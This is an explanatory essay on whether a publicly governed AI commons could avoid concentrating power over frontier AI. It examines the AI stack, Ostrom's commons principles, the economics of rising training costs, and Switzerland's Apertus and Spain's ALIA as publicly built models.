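# Could a publicly governed AI commons avoid the concentration of power seen in corporate and national AI, and what political will would it need?

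## What a publicly governed AI commons would be

A small number of companies make frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These companies, and increasingly a few governments, decide who may use the models, at what price and for what purposes. A publicly governed AI commons is one form of public AI, a family of alternatives with public access, public purposes and some degree of public control. In such a commons, people share the resources that AI needs, and institutions answerable to the public set the rules for sharing them, rather than shareholders or a single executive.

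Supporters hope that a publicly governed AI commons would counter the concentration of power, in which fewer and fewer actors can build, withhold or direct frontier AI. AI involves more than one resource, so whether a commons could do this depends first on which resources people would share.

### The AI stack

Engineers describe an AI service as a stack of layers, each depending on the ones below. The bottom layer is compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs models. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, divides compute into specialised chips, the software that lets developers use them (mostly Nvidia's CUDA), and the data centres that network thousands of chips into one machine. The next layer is data, which consists of the text, images and recordings from which a model learns, and the smaller curated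 sets that developers use for later training and for testing. Above that is the model, which consists of an architecture and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The top layer is the service that runs the model for users, which also needs compute every time the model produces an answer.

Use depletes some of these layers and leaves others intact. When one laboratory uses an hour of chip time, nobody else can use that hour, and the same is true of electricity, hosting capacity and engineers' time. Published model weights (open weights) and datasets can be copied any number of times without leaving less for others, but they still need upkeep. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out that cleaning a dataset, documenting its origins, managing consent and defending its licence all take scarce labour. His preprint, *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, classifies shared AI institutions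 by the layer they pool and the governance they apply to it, and adds energy and a layer of benchmarks and software tools to the stack. A benchmark that nobody maintains loses its value as its questions leak into training data.

A developer who publishes weights gives away the layer that costs almost nothing to copy, but everything needed to run the model remains scarce. According to the Public AI Network (2024), a group that advocates public investment in AI, builders of public models without public compute to serve them have to release them as open source if anyone is to use them. The builders then depend on outside funding while commercial hosting companies profit from their work. Garrido-Merchán concludes from cases like this that an institution that pools only one layer leaves its product exposed at the others. For example, if members pool computing time to train a model but its developer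 keeps the weights private, power over the model stays with the developer.

### Five arrangements for one model

Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) observed in *An Alternative to Regulation* that the same model weights may be public, private or open-source. The difference is the institution around them, and people often treat five different institutional arrangements as one.

Under open access, the developer posts a model's weights and anyone may download them. Users don't have to join anything or help maintain the model, and they have no say in the next version.

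In a governed commons, a defined community holds a resource and sets, monitors and enforces the rules for its use, which may well restrict access. Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected 310 hours of speech in te reo Māori from 2,500 people within ten days and trained a model on its own hardware. It also wrote a licence meant to prevent others from using the data against the community (Kostakis and Tympas, 2025, *AI as commons*). Although these recordings are less open than a dataset scraped from the web, they are much closer to a commons.

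A public option is a service in which a public body runs the model, or pays someone to run it, and offers it to everyone in competition with private services. Its users are customers and citizens rather than members, so they influence it through elections and agency procedures.

State ownership means that the government has legal title to the chips, the weights or the laboratory. This gives the government control but does not determine whom the system serves, since a state can own a model and keep it secret. Sieker and colleagues hold that, conversely, infrastructure can count as public without belonging to the state, so long as the public controls it.

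With public shareholding, a government or public fund buys stock in the company that makes the model. It receives its share of any dividend and can vote if the stock carries voting rights. With a tenth of the votes, it can still lose every contested decision, and the company's managers continue to run the model as before.

These arrangements can be combined. For example, a state-owned computing centre could host a commons of research institutions and also sell a public option to everyone else. The arrangements still have to be judged separately, because broad access, a share of the profits and a say in decisions are different benefits.

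### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

The standard objection to any commons comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who argued in 1968 that a shared resource will inevitably be overused. A herder who adds an animal to a common pasture keeps the whole gain but bears only a fraction of the damage, so every herder adds animals until the grass is gone. Garrido-Merchán quotes Hardin's phrase "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". Hardin's readers concluded that only private property or outside coercion could prevent this ruin.

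The same arithmetic applies to computing. Suppose 100 institutions share a cluster of chips with no rules. An extra job is worth 10 to the institution that submits it, but the delays it causes set back each of the 100 members, including the one that submitted it, by 0.5, or 50 in total. The institution still comes out 9.5 ahead, so it submits the job. If all 100 do the same, each gains 10 from its own job and loses 50 to the combined delays, leaving it 40 worse off.

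The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied to Hardin in 1990, in work that later brought her the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences. She showed that Hardin had described open access, a pasture with no membership and no rules. The irrigation systems, inshore fisheries, alpine pastures and forests she studied had both membership and rules, and many had lasted for centuries. She compared the survivors with the failures and identified eight design principles that long-lived commons tend to share. Her evidence establishes that users can govern a shared resource under certain conditions, but not that they usually will.

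Here is how the eight principles might look in the invented cluster.

The commons first needs clear boundaries, so a charter names the 100 member institutions (universities, hospitals, libraries, some small firms), explains how newcomers apply, and defines what members share, say 8 million chip-hours a year. What members take must also fit local conditions and match what they contribute. Each pays a fee scaled to its budget, or lends engineers or data instead, and receives a basic allotment of 50,000 hours. These allotments total 5 million hours, leaving 3 million for projects too large for any single allotment. Under Ostrom's principle of collective choice, an assembly with one vote per member elects the committee that picks those projects, and the assembly can rewrite the committee's criteria. Monitors who answer to the members publish how many hours each institution used and for what.

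If a member secretly sold its hours to a software company, it would forfeit the same number of hours from its next allotment. A second sale would shut it out of the large projects for a year, and a third would lead to a vote on expulsion. These penalties follow Ostrom's finding that lasting commons use graduated sanctions. If the member said the sale was a legitimate joint project, a panel of other members would hear the dispute within two weeks at little cost, which meets the principle of accessible conflict resolution.

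The first of the two remaining principles is that the government must recognise the members' right to make these rules, so that no minister can informally reassign computing hours. The second is that governance should be nested: departments divide an institution's allotment, institutions govern the cluster, and several clusters form a federation that bargains for chips and electricity.

The analogy with pastures is limited because Ostrom's resources were hard to fence off, whereas compute is easy to meter and withhold. Garrido-Merchán concludes that exclusion is the default for compute. A shared cluster is therefore at less risk from unauthorized users than from its own operator or the ministry that funds it, since either could lock the members out. In existing public computing pools, administrators rather than users already decide who is eligible and who gets time, which is why he rates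 these pools weak on collective choice, though strong on monitoring.

Sanctions also reach only members. If the cluster publishes a model, the richest companies can take it, contribute nothing, and gain more from it than anyone else because they have the means to exploit it. Kostakis and Tympas see a precedent in GNU/Linux, the free operating system that volunteers built in the 1990s and that now runs much of the infrastructure of the largest technology companies. The usual remedy is reciprocal licences, which oblige those who take to give something back, though Garrido-Merchán counts their enforceability among the open problems. He also rates graduated sanctions among the least developed parts of the field, but this is his own qualitative judgement, which he offers as an overview rather than a measurement.

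A commons can be self-governed without being publicly governed. A club of 100 universities could satisfy all eight principles while giving other citizens no say. Garrido-Merchán defines a commons as distinct from both private control and command by statute, but a publicly governed commons also needs the wider public to have some control over the charter. Seats for public representatives, open accounts and a charter that only a legislature can amend would provide that control, though each would also give politicians a way to influence the commons.

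### What the proposals expect public AI to do

As far as the Public AI Network knows, the phrase "public AI" comes from an article by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders, whose idea is a public option. In his essay *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier proposes that the US government fund foundation models, the large general models on which developers build more specialised ones, and provide them as a service under a transparent and accountable agency. He says outright that public AI should not replace private companies, but he expects it to make them match or beat a public baseline of price, quality and ethical practice, much as a public health insurance plan would put pressure on private insurers.

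This kind of discipline depends on customers being able to leave, so it works only where the public model meets their needs. Vincent and colleagues warned in 2023 that public AI may become irrelevant if it can't compete with private options, although a government would still gain expertise from building it. A cheap and competent public model might hold down the price of everyday tasks, but it would do much less to weaken a company's control over a capability that the public model lacks.

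Schneier relies on regulation as well as competition. *Policy 101*, a primer by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir from the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation at Harvard, adopts a definition from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, that combines publicly owned layers of the stack with utility-style regulation of private firms. According to Sieker and colleagues' summary, the Vanderbilt plan would have regulators break up monopolistic control over several linked layers and require companies to serve all customers on equal terms.

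The Public AI Network's 2024 paper puts more weight on exit. It requires access for everyone, free or at cost; accountability, with ultimate control in public hands; and permanent public goods, funded so that no private owner can later enclose them. Users would always have a decent, inexpensive provider to turn to, which would set a baseline for price and quality across the market. Permanence matters because a provider that may close in three years is of little use to a hospital choosing what to build on. The most ambitious form the paper describes is a public utility spanning the whole AI stack, modeled on the BBC and the US Postal Service. In 2024 the Network could not name any AI utility of that kind.

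Sieker and colleagues want builders as well as users to be able to leave proprietary AI systems. Their central goal is for there always to be at least one fully open-source model, with code and training data published alongside the weights, that is nearly as capable as the best proprietary ones. The state would coordinate public, civic and commercial contributors and reduce dependence on dominant firms where it can, but they do not ask it to own the whole stack.

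Their main tool grades AI projects by how public they are on three dimensions. Public attributes include openness and interoperability. Public functions are the social purposes that a project serves. Public control covers oversight and governance, and can extend to public funding and production. The resulting scale has six levels. The lowest is for components that companies give away, such as Meta's software library PyTorch, and the second is for commercial platforms that serve public ends, such as the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The third is for publicly funded supercomputers, and the fourth is for public components such as Common Voice, Mozilla's open collection of donated speech. OLMo, a fully open model that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI trained on Google's machines, is on the fifth level, and ALIA, a Spanish model from a public supercomputing centre, is on the sixth.

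The ladder is useful for comparing projects, but a higher level does not always mean more public control. The white paper rates public control over computing power as low at OLMo's level and higher at the two levels below it. It also describes the top level as free of commercial dependencies, but says elsewhere that even massive public investment in data centres would rely on Nvidia's chips.

Fewer people advocate outright replacement. Kostakis and Tympas come closest by demanding that AI tools and infrastructure belong to communities instead of monopolies. They rely on the claim that smaller, specialised models can match larger ones. Te Hiku's success supports this claim for speech in one language. But for general frontier models, Sieker and colleagues conclude from the evidence that a public developer would need computing power comparable to that of the major commercial laboratories, and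 that many techniques for making small models good start from a large one.

### Four tests

A project can rank high on a ladder of publicness without changing who holds power over AI. Four tests assess more directly whether a project changes that.

The test of scale is whether the arrangement can stay near the frontier. Both discipline and exit weaken as the public model falls behind.

Control of an AI commons depends on who allocates the compute, chooses what to train and sets the terms of release, and on whether the people affected can change those decisions.

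Capture happens when a company, a faction or an officeholder makes a public institution serve their own ends. The test of an AI commons is who could capture it, and that includes its chip supplier and cloud host as well as the minister who signs its budget.

To last, a publicly governed AI commons needs continued funding, because chips wear out and engineers need salaries. It therefore needs political will, meaning readiness to pay for the policy, to accept binding limits under it, and to defend it against opponents over several budgets and elections.

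## Why control of frontier AI concentrates

A public AI developer would need the same chips, electricity and engineers as the leading companies and would face the same training costs. These costs, and shortages of the inputs, explain much of why so few organisations reach the frontier. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes how. Competition was fierce when Korinek and Vipra surveyed the market in November 2024. On a leaderboard where users compare models' answers, the top model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth-ranked one. But they warned that AI could repeat the history of digital platforms, where many companies entered, lost money for years and dropped out, until one or a few dominated.

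### Fixed costs and the number of firms

Training a foundation model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, while serving one more user costs comparatively little. The company with the most customers can therefore achieve the lowest training cost per customer. One model can also write code, plan a holiday and answer health questions, so its owner collects revenue from many markets. Korinek and Vipra conclude that as training costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers.

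The Cournot model, a textbook model of competition, quantifies this. Suppose the price of an AI service is P = a − bQ, where Q is the total quantity sold, a is the price at which demand falls to zero, and b is how much the price falls with each additional unit sold. Each of n identical firms pays a fixed cost F to have a model and c for every unit it sells.

Each firm chooses the quantity that earns it the most, given what the others sell. In equilibrium each sells (a − c)/(b(n + 1)), and the price exceeds the running cost c by (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying the two gives each firm's profit before fixed cost, S/(n + 1)², where S = (a − c)²/b measures the size of the market. A firm survives only if this profit covers the fixed cost F, so the number of survivors is √(S/F) − 1, rounded down.

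In a hypothetical market with S = 400, nine firms can survive if the fixed cost is 4, four if it is 16, and only one if it is 100. Customers pay more when there are fewer firms, because the margin over running cost is a tenth of (a − c) with nine firms, a fifth with four, and half of it with one.

The market may also grow. If S rises to 1,600 while F rises from 4 to 16, there is still room for nine firms. Korinek and Vipra expect both costs and revenues to rise but say it is unclear which will rise faster.

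The Cournot model's assumptions are fairly favorable to small competitors. If near-identical AI models compete on price alone, a second entrant drives the price down to running cost, and neither company recovers its training costs. Korinek and Vipra thought the 2024 market was close to this. Companies can stay in such a market while investors or a profitable parent company cover their losses, so having many competitors in one year doesn't prove that the market can support them all.

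The model also implies that when private firms are only breaking even, a publicly funded developer replaces one of them without increasing the number of frontier developers. With F = 16, four private firms each earn exactly 16 before fixed cost, so they break even. Suppose a government adds a fifth developer that behaves like the others but has its losses covered by taxpayers. Each developer's profit before fixed cost drops to 400/36, or about 11, so the private firms can no longer pay for their models and one of them exits, leaving three private developers and one public one.

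### A budget instead of a profit

A public developer doesn't have to recover its training costs from customers, but a legislature has to approve the money, and the amount needed keeps growing. Korinek and Vipra report that developers increased the compute behind leading models 4.1-fold a year over 15 years. Chips became cheaper, so spending grew more slowly, by about 3.1-fold a year in a 2023 estimate by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Such estimates usually count only the final training run, not the trial runs before it. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues estimated lower growth of two- to threefold a year over eight years. At that rate, the largest models would cost more than $1 billion to train by 2027. Epoch put the compute cost of Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 at $130 million. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives a growth rate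 of 3.5-fold in *Frontier AI initiative* but doesn't show how it arrived at the number.

How long a fixed public budget can fund frontier training depends on how fast the cost grows. Let F be the cost of one frontier training run today, g the factor by which that cost grows each year, and B the most the public body may spend on one run. After t years a run costs F × gᵗ. The body can keep up until this reaches B, after ln(B/F)/ln(g) years.

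| Yearly growth in cost | Budget of 10 times today's cost | Budget of 100 times today's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 3.1-fold | 2.0 years | 4.1 years |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |

If costs grew 2.5-fold a year, a government whose annual budget could pay for ten of today's frontier training runs could no longer afford one after about two and a half years. Ten times as much money would only double that time. An ordinary budget increase of 10% every year would extend it from 2.5 years to 2.8. These figures assume that the legislature renews the money every year. If it instead made a single grant worth ten of today's runs and the developer trained one frontier model a year, the grant would pay for three models (1 + 2.5 + 6.25 = 9.75 times today's cost) and leave almost nothing for a fourth.

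A company faces the same rising costs, but a successful model brings it revenue and makes investors willing to fund the next one. A public developer that releases an excellent free model can only use that success to argue for more money from the finance ministry. The test of durability is hardest to pass here, because supporters have to win a much larger appropriation every couple of years, possibly from a different government each time.

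The public body's money would last longer if cost growth slowed or if the body deliberately stayed behind the frontier. Korinek and Vipra point out that cost growth must slow eventually, since no sector can outgrow the whole economy forever. If costs grew 1.2-fold a year, the same budget of 10F would last more than twelve years. If the public body always trained models like those the leaders trained a year earlier, it would pay at most the previous year's cost, and its money would last a year longer. Last year's capabilities are probably enough for a tax office, but a model that lags puts less pressure on the leading companies.

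### Chips, power and capital spending

Even a project with a generous budget has to buy the most important hardware from a few sellers. Nvidia accounted for about 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, in 2023, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data to April 2026. Other near-monopolists supply Nvidia or the factories that make its chips. New competitors appear slowly because chips take years to design, factories are very expensive to build, and developers have already written their software for Nvidia's products.

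Shortages have since spread beyond chips. Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* described spring 2026 bottlenecks in memory chips, fibre-optic cable, electric power and land for data centres. An analyst told the paper that even the largest buyers had to wait or pay more. Shortages favour buyers who can order early and in bulk, and a university consortium waiting for a grant decision can do neither.

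The largest buyers are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Mint reported that together they made $410 billion in capital investments in 2025. By April 2026 they planned to spend as much as $725 billion that year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of *Financial Times* reporting, puts their third-quarter spending at $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier, and their possible total for 2026 at $740 billion. Most of the money goes into chips and data centres, which train models but also run them for customers and host ordinary cloud services. Still, a laboratory inside one of these companies can use machines that it could never justify buying for itself.

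Investors may also have come to dislike this level of spending. In the third quarter, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had a combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus investment) of about -$45 billion, down from $36 billion a year earlier. The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results. If shareholders forced them to cut back, the growth rate g in the budget calculation would probably fall, and a public developer would find it easier to keep up.

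Ownership of large AI machines has shifted sharply from the public sector to companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) classified the owner of each machine in its dataset as private, public or mixed, and added up the machines' performance. The private share rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The real shift may be even larger, because companies are less likely than public owners to publish details of their systems. However, many public institutions have access to machines they don't own, because they rent time on private ones through cloud services.

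Governments control some of what the companies need, including public land, water and much of the planning for electricity. *Before the Stack Hardens*, a working paper on public options, argues that governments should use this control to secure rights such as audit and exit while the data centres are still under construction. Permits give governments much less bargaining power once the data centres are built.

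### Users and staff

When people use a chatbot, the company that runs it can see which answers they accept, rewrite or abandon. It can train the next version on these records, which a newcomer without users doesn't have. The improved product can then attract more users, and the company can collect more records from them.

Korinek and Vipra think this loop is real but weaker than it was for digital platforms. User data isn't the main source of improvement in foundation models, and one ChatGPT user gains little directly when another joins, whereas a social network is useless without other members. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a lagging firm can even have the advantage if the benefit of additional data shrinks fast enough.

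Habit may protect the leading company more than data does. People keep using the product they know, and someone who already pays a flat monthly subscription has little reason to pay for a second one. A public service of equal quality could still struggle to attract those users.

Access to training data has also become less equal. Google can train on YouTube videos and Meta on Facebook posts, while websites have begun to block the crawlers that collect text for AI developers. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 finding that 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's crawler. Developers increasingly use their existing models to generate artificial training data instead. This makes them less dependent on other people's text, but it takes compute, which is also scarce.

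Engineers and researchers also concentrate in the laboratories with the most compute, because they want to build the most advanced models and work with each other. A new laboratory therefore has to pay people extra to leave a market leader. The best are worth the extra pay, since a more efficient training method can save a large part of the compute bill. These skills take several years to acquire, so higher salaries mostly move people between employers at first. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022, so universities are also losing the people who would train the next generation. A public laboratory on civil-service pay would have to compete with these employers for staff.

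Large companies have even absorbed the staff of whole laboratories without formally buying the laboratories. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the employees of the start-up Inflection AI, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra think the growing cost of frontier models played an important part in this deal and in similar ones at Amazon and Google.

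### Cloud owners and laboratories

A laboratory without its own data centres has to rent compute, often from a company that is also its investor and competitor. According to the OECD, three companies had 74% of the global cloud market in 2023. Korinek and Vipra describe the best-known case, in which Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. Since Microsoft was also developing its own models, they thought it could use this position to strangle OpenAI.

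That arrangement has since loosened. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, built a dataset of business ties from public documents, including an April 2026 report that calls the partnership "transactional, not exclusive". OpenAI also offers its models through Google's cloud, and Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with each other. A laboratory with several cloud providers is less vulnerable to any one of them, but the same few cloud companies now have an interest in several of the leading laboratories.

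Chip suppliers also finance their customers. In February 2026 the press reported that Nvidia was planning to invest in OpenAI, a major user of its chips, though the reported sums ranged from $20 billion to $100 billion. Cen and colleagues warn that circular financing, in which companies invest in one another, can inflate their market value. It can also determine which laboratories get enough money to grow.

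Such links also have benefits. If one company owns both the cloud and the model, customers pay one profit margin instead of two, and engineers can design the chips and the model for each other, as Google has done with its own AI chips. But a public developer would probably rent compute from a company that sells rival models, so part of its budget would become a competitor's profit.

### Using the best model to build the next one

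AI laboratories use their own models to write code and help with research. Korinek and Vipra call the result an intelligence feedback loop, in which the laboratory with the best internal model works faster and so builds the next model sooner.

Suppose a laboratory is three months ahead of its rival, and its newest model makes its researchers 20% faster. For three months the rival doesn't have this tool, so the leader does 3.6 months' worth of work while the rival does three, and the lead grows to 3.6 months. If the same thing happens with the next two models, the lead grows to 4.3 months, then to 5.2. This continues only if nothing else closes the gap. The rival may hire away some of the leader's staff or learn from its published work, and the leader may find each improvement harder than the last. If these effects reduce the lead by more than 0.6 months in the first round, it shrinks overall.

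In the extreme case where a model could improve itself without human help, Korinek and Vipra expect that competitors would fall ever further behind and a large monopoly would form. A public developer that had planned to stay a year behind would then face a widening gap in capability, even if its delay remained a year.

AI companies report that AI does a growing part of their work, but their figures are little help in judging whether this lets the leading company get further ahead. Google, for example, announced in late 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. This is Google's own count, and it measures the amount of code, which may include a lot of routine work, rather than how much sooner Google finished its next model.

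The changes at the top of the market are better evidence, and so far they count against a compounding lead. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, so on this theory OpenAI had the best research tool in the world. About a year later, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4. OpenAI's improved model still ranked first, but it had only a 55.3% chance of beating Google's best model in a direct comparison. The OECD's data to April 2026 also show developers overtaking one another every few months. But rankings cover only models that customers can use, so a laboratory that kept its best model for internal research could be much further ahead than its ranking indicates. A lead could also start to compound as AI takes over harder parts of the research.

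### What pulls the other way

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Over the same period, the number of developers of these models rose from 9 to 47, and the number of models from 22 to 453.

The OECD also tracks what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, the best performance that a customer can get at each price. The number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and a model typically stays on it for only a few months. The eight include specialised start-ups as well as the technology giants. Not all of them make the most capable models, because a cheap model of middling quality can also be the best at its price. Cheaper AI doesn't always mean a smaller bill, because an AI agent that works through a long task by itself uses far more text than a chatbot answering a question,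 and companies charge by the amount of text.

Efficiency gains help developers who trail the frontier more than those trying to enter it. As training methods and chips improve, anyone can reproduce last year's capabilities for less than the leaders paid. But the leaders have the same methods and chips, and they have used the savings to train larger models. This is why spending on frontier training could roughly triple every year even as the price of compute fell.

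Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models. If that is right, a closed laboratory has only a few months to charge a premium for a new capability before others can download something comparable. A public institution with the compute to run an open-weight model could adapt it for a small fraction of the cost of training its own.

The weakness of this route is that it depends on somebody else releasing the next open model. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta gave away its Llama models because it had started late, could matter in the market only by offering free models, and earned its money from advertising anyway. A company in that position may stop releasing open models once it catches up or needs the revenue. Its licence may also carry conditions, as Llama's did for companies with 700 million or more monthly users. If future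 models are dangerous enough, open release may no longer be acceptable. To carry on if open releases stopped, a public institution would need the money and staff to train its own models rather than only adapt other people's.

New companies can still reach the top. Elon Musk's xAI had a model in third place on the leaderboard 17 months after its founding. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the market is open to "someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". That is encouraging for a rich government, but much less so for a group of public institutions with small budgets, such as libraries.

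### Do several rivals mean dispersed power?

Competition among several strong AI companies limits what each can do. If one raises its prices or refuses a customer, the customer can go to another. For everyday uses of AI, this has dispersed power, largely without public AI.

It works less well for a capability that only one company has. OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors. A four-month head start may not matter much to someone drafting letters, but could matter a great deal in finance or cybersecurity. During those months, the developer chooses who gets access.

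Rivals can also depend on the same suppliers. Cen and colleagues started from 36 model developers, collected more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract who supplies, funds or works with whom. In compute and hardware, 740 companies had such ties, but the ties were as concentrated as if about 18 companies had shared them equally. For models, 1,204 companies had ties, which were as concentrated as if about 28 companies had shared them equally.

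These numbers count relationships rather than sales, and they favour companies that the English-language press writes about. Cen and colleagues believe revenue would probably show even more concentration. Their conclusion that concentration is rising is less certain. Two of their measures support it, but the equivalent number of equal companies has also risen, which by their own definition means the ties are becoming more evenly spread.

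Concentration doesn't prove that anyone is abusing a market, though policy debates often assume it does. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a firm can have a large market share simply because it is more efficient. For the question of power, whether developers could buy chips elsewhere if Nvidia stopped selling to them matters more than whether Nvidia overcharges. Even eight competing laboratories would all face the same problem at once if they all needed its chips. Governments can use such chokepoints too. Almost all leading models come from the United States or China, so those two governments could restrict most of the frontier in the name of security.

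Competition gives people even less influence over what the laboratories build. A customer can switch from one chatbot to another but can't vote on which capabilities a company develops next or what risks it takes. Competition can also make those risks worse, since a laboratory that spends extra time on safety may fall behind. Korinek and Vipra accept that if AI becomes dangerous enough, governments may have to give up some competition for safety. Those governments would then need another way to hold the remaining developers accountable.

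Public bodies take part in this market mostly as customers. Cen and colleagues ranked organisations by whether they mainly provide or receive AI goods and services. Chip and data-centre companies ranked at the top, while US federal agencies and the US military were near the bottom. A public laboratory that trained its own model on rented machines would move up a few places, but it would still rank below the cloud company and the chipmaker.

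## Apertus and ALIA: language models built with public money

Switzerland and Spain have each trained a large language model, Apertus and ALIA respectively, on a publicly funded supercomputer. Both machines use Nvidia chips, but neither country had to rent them from a cloud company that sells rival models. The two projects show what a public developer can build on a modest budget once it has its own supercomputer.

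### How Switzerland built Apertus

Two federal institutes of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, lead the Swiss AI Initiative, which began in December 2023. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* puts the initial investment at more than 10 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The ETH Domain, a group of federal universities and research institutes, added 20 million Swiss francs, and companies and donors also contribute.

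The initiative trained Apertus (Latin for "open") on Alps, a supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia processors at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. It released the first version in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Training the larger model took about 6 million GPU hours on up to 4,096 processors, excluding failures and downtime (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). Alps had never run a job of this size, and slow file storage and a fault in an Nvidia driver disrupted the early runs. The team estimates that it could now train the model in about 90 days on 4,096 processors, or almost 9 million GPU hours.

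The training text contains 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. The team used only openly available data and respected the opt-outs that websites publish for AI crawlers. If a site was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, the team also removed its pages from copies of the web made years earlier. *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026) reports that this removed 8% of the English data and 4% of the non-English data. The team also skipped some tokens when correcting the model's predictions, to keep the model from memorizing whole passages.

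Anyone may use Apertus commercially under its Apache 2.0 licence. The team published the training code, the data recipes and intermediate versions of the weights, so outsiders can inspect how it made the model. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) assesses the public summary of the training data for a later version. It gives the summary's general information 82 out of 100 for completeness but only 48 for clarity.

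Users have much less influence over the next version. Two EPFL professors, Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut, lead the project with Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich. The initiative has a steering committee and gets part of its funding from the ETH Board, which oversees the ETH Domain. Researchers can apply for computing time on Alps for their own projects if their team includes someone from a Swiss academic institution. Other people can try the model at hackathons or report bad answers in a public repository. None of this gives users a vote on what the team trains next.

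The team also wrote the charter for how Apertus should answer, which Schlag describes as "our current view on how AI models ought to behave". During training, other open-weight models evaluated Apertus's answers against this charter, without direct human feedback. Apertus is closer to open access than to a governed commons, because anyone may use the model but a small group of publicly employed scientists sets its rules.

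### Spain's ALIA

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) trained ALIA for the Spanish government on its MareNostrum 5 supercomputer. The main model, which has 40 billion parameters, had trained for more than eight months and processed 6.9 trillion tokens when the prime minister announced its release, according to BSC's *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure*. The *ALIA-40b Model Card* lists 9.37 trillion training tokens for the finished base model, in 35 European languages and computer code. Like Apertus, ALIA has an Apache 2.0 licence and public training scripts. BSC has also published the examples it used to turn the base model into an assistant.

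The government budgeted €10.2 million to create the model. This excludes the cost of running MareNostrum 5, whose upgrade alone cost more than €150 million, according to El Español's *El fracaso de ALIA, el buque insignia de Óscar López* (2026).

ALIA is closer to elected politicians than Apertus is. Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation, promotes it as critical infrastructure, and voters can hold his government responsible for it. But this also ties the model's reputation to his. The Spanish newspaper's headline calls ALIA both a failure and the minister's flagship. A new government might keep the supercomputer but drop a model it associates with its predecessor. The Bertelsmann white paper puts ALIA on the highest level of its ladder of publicness, but readers can infer little about this risk from that ranking.

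### How far behind the frontier they are

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For Apertus 70B, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the team's own estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴. The same calculation for ALIA gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴, a third as much. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, an open-weight model released 14 months before Apertus. That is more than five times the Apertus figure. The leading closed laboratories don't publish comparable numbers.

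But compute doesn't explain the whole gap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million GPU hours to train its V3 model (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). That is less than half of what the main Apertus run used, and V3 was a much stronger model, although the figure excludes earlier experiments and the chips were different. Apertus also had less of the later training that teaches a model to reason and use tools. The team left large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, for version 1.5.

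Schlag describes the first Apertus as comparable to Meta's Llama 3 family, whose first models were released in April 2024. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, says in Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that it was about two years behind the best American models at launch. This is one practitioner's estimate, though his employer has no obvious reason to understate the model's quality.

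Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. The team trained the 70B model on another 2 trillion tokens and added image understanding, experimental speech input and an optional reasoning mode. In benchmark results the team published, it still trails open-weight models of similar size by a wide margin, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Since the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the closed ones in May 2026, a public office that wants the most capable model on its own machines will usually do better with a company's open-weight model.

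Version 2.0 is meant to narrow the gap. In May 2026, Schlag planned to release it by the end of the year and include a model up to ten times larger. By October, the team was training it on thousands of processors and had moved the release to 2027, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. Schlag says it will be the largest model the team can train on its own infrastructure.

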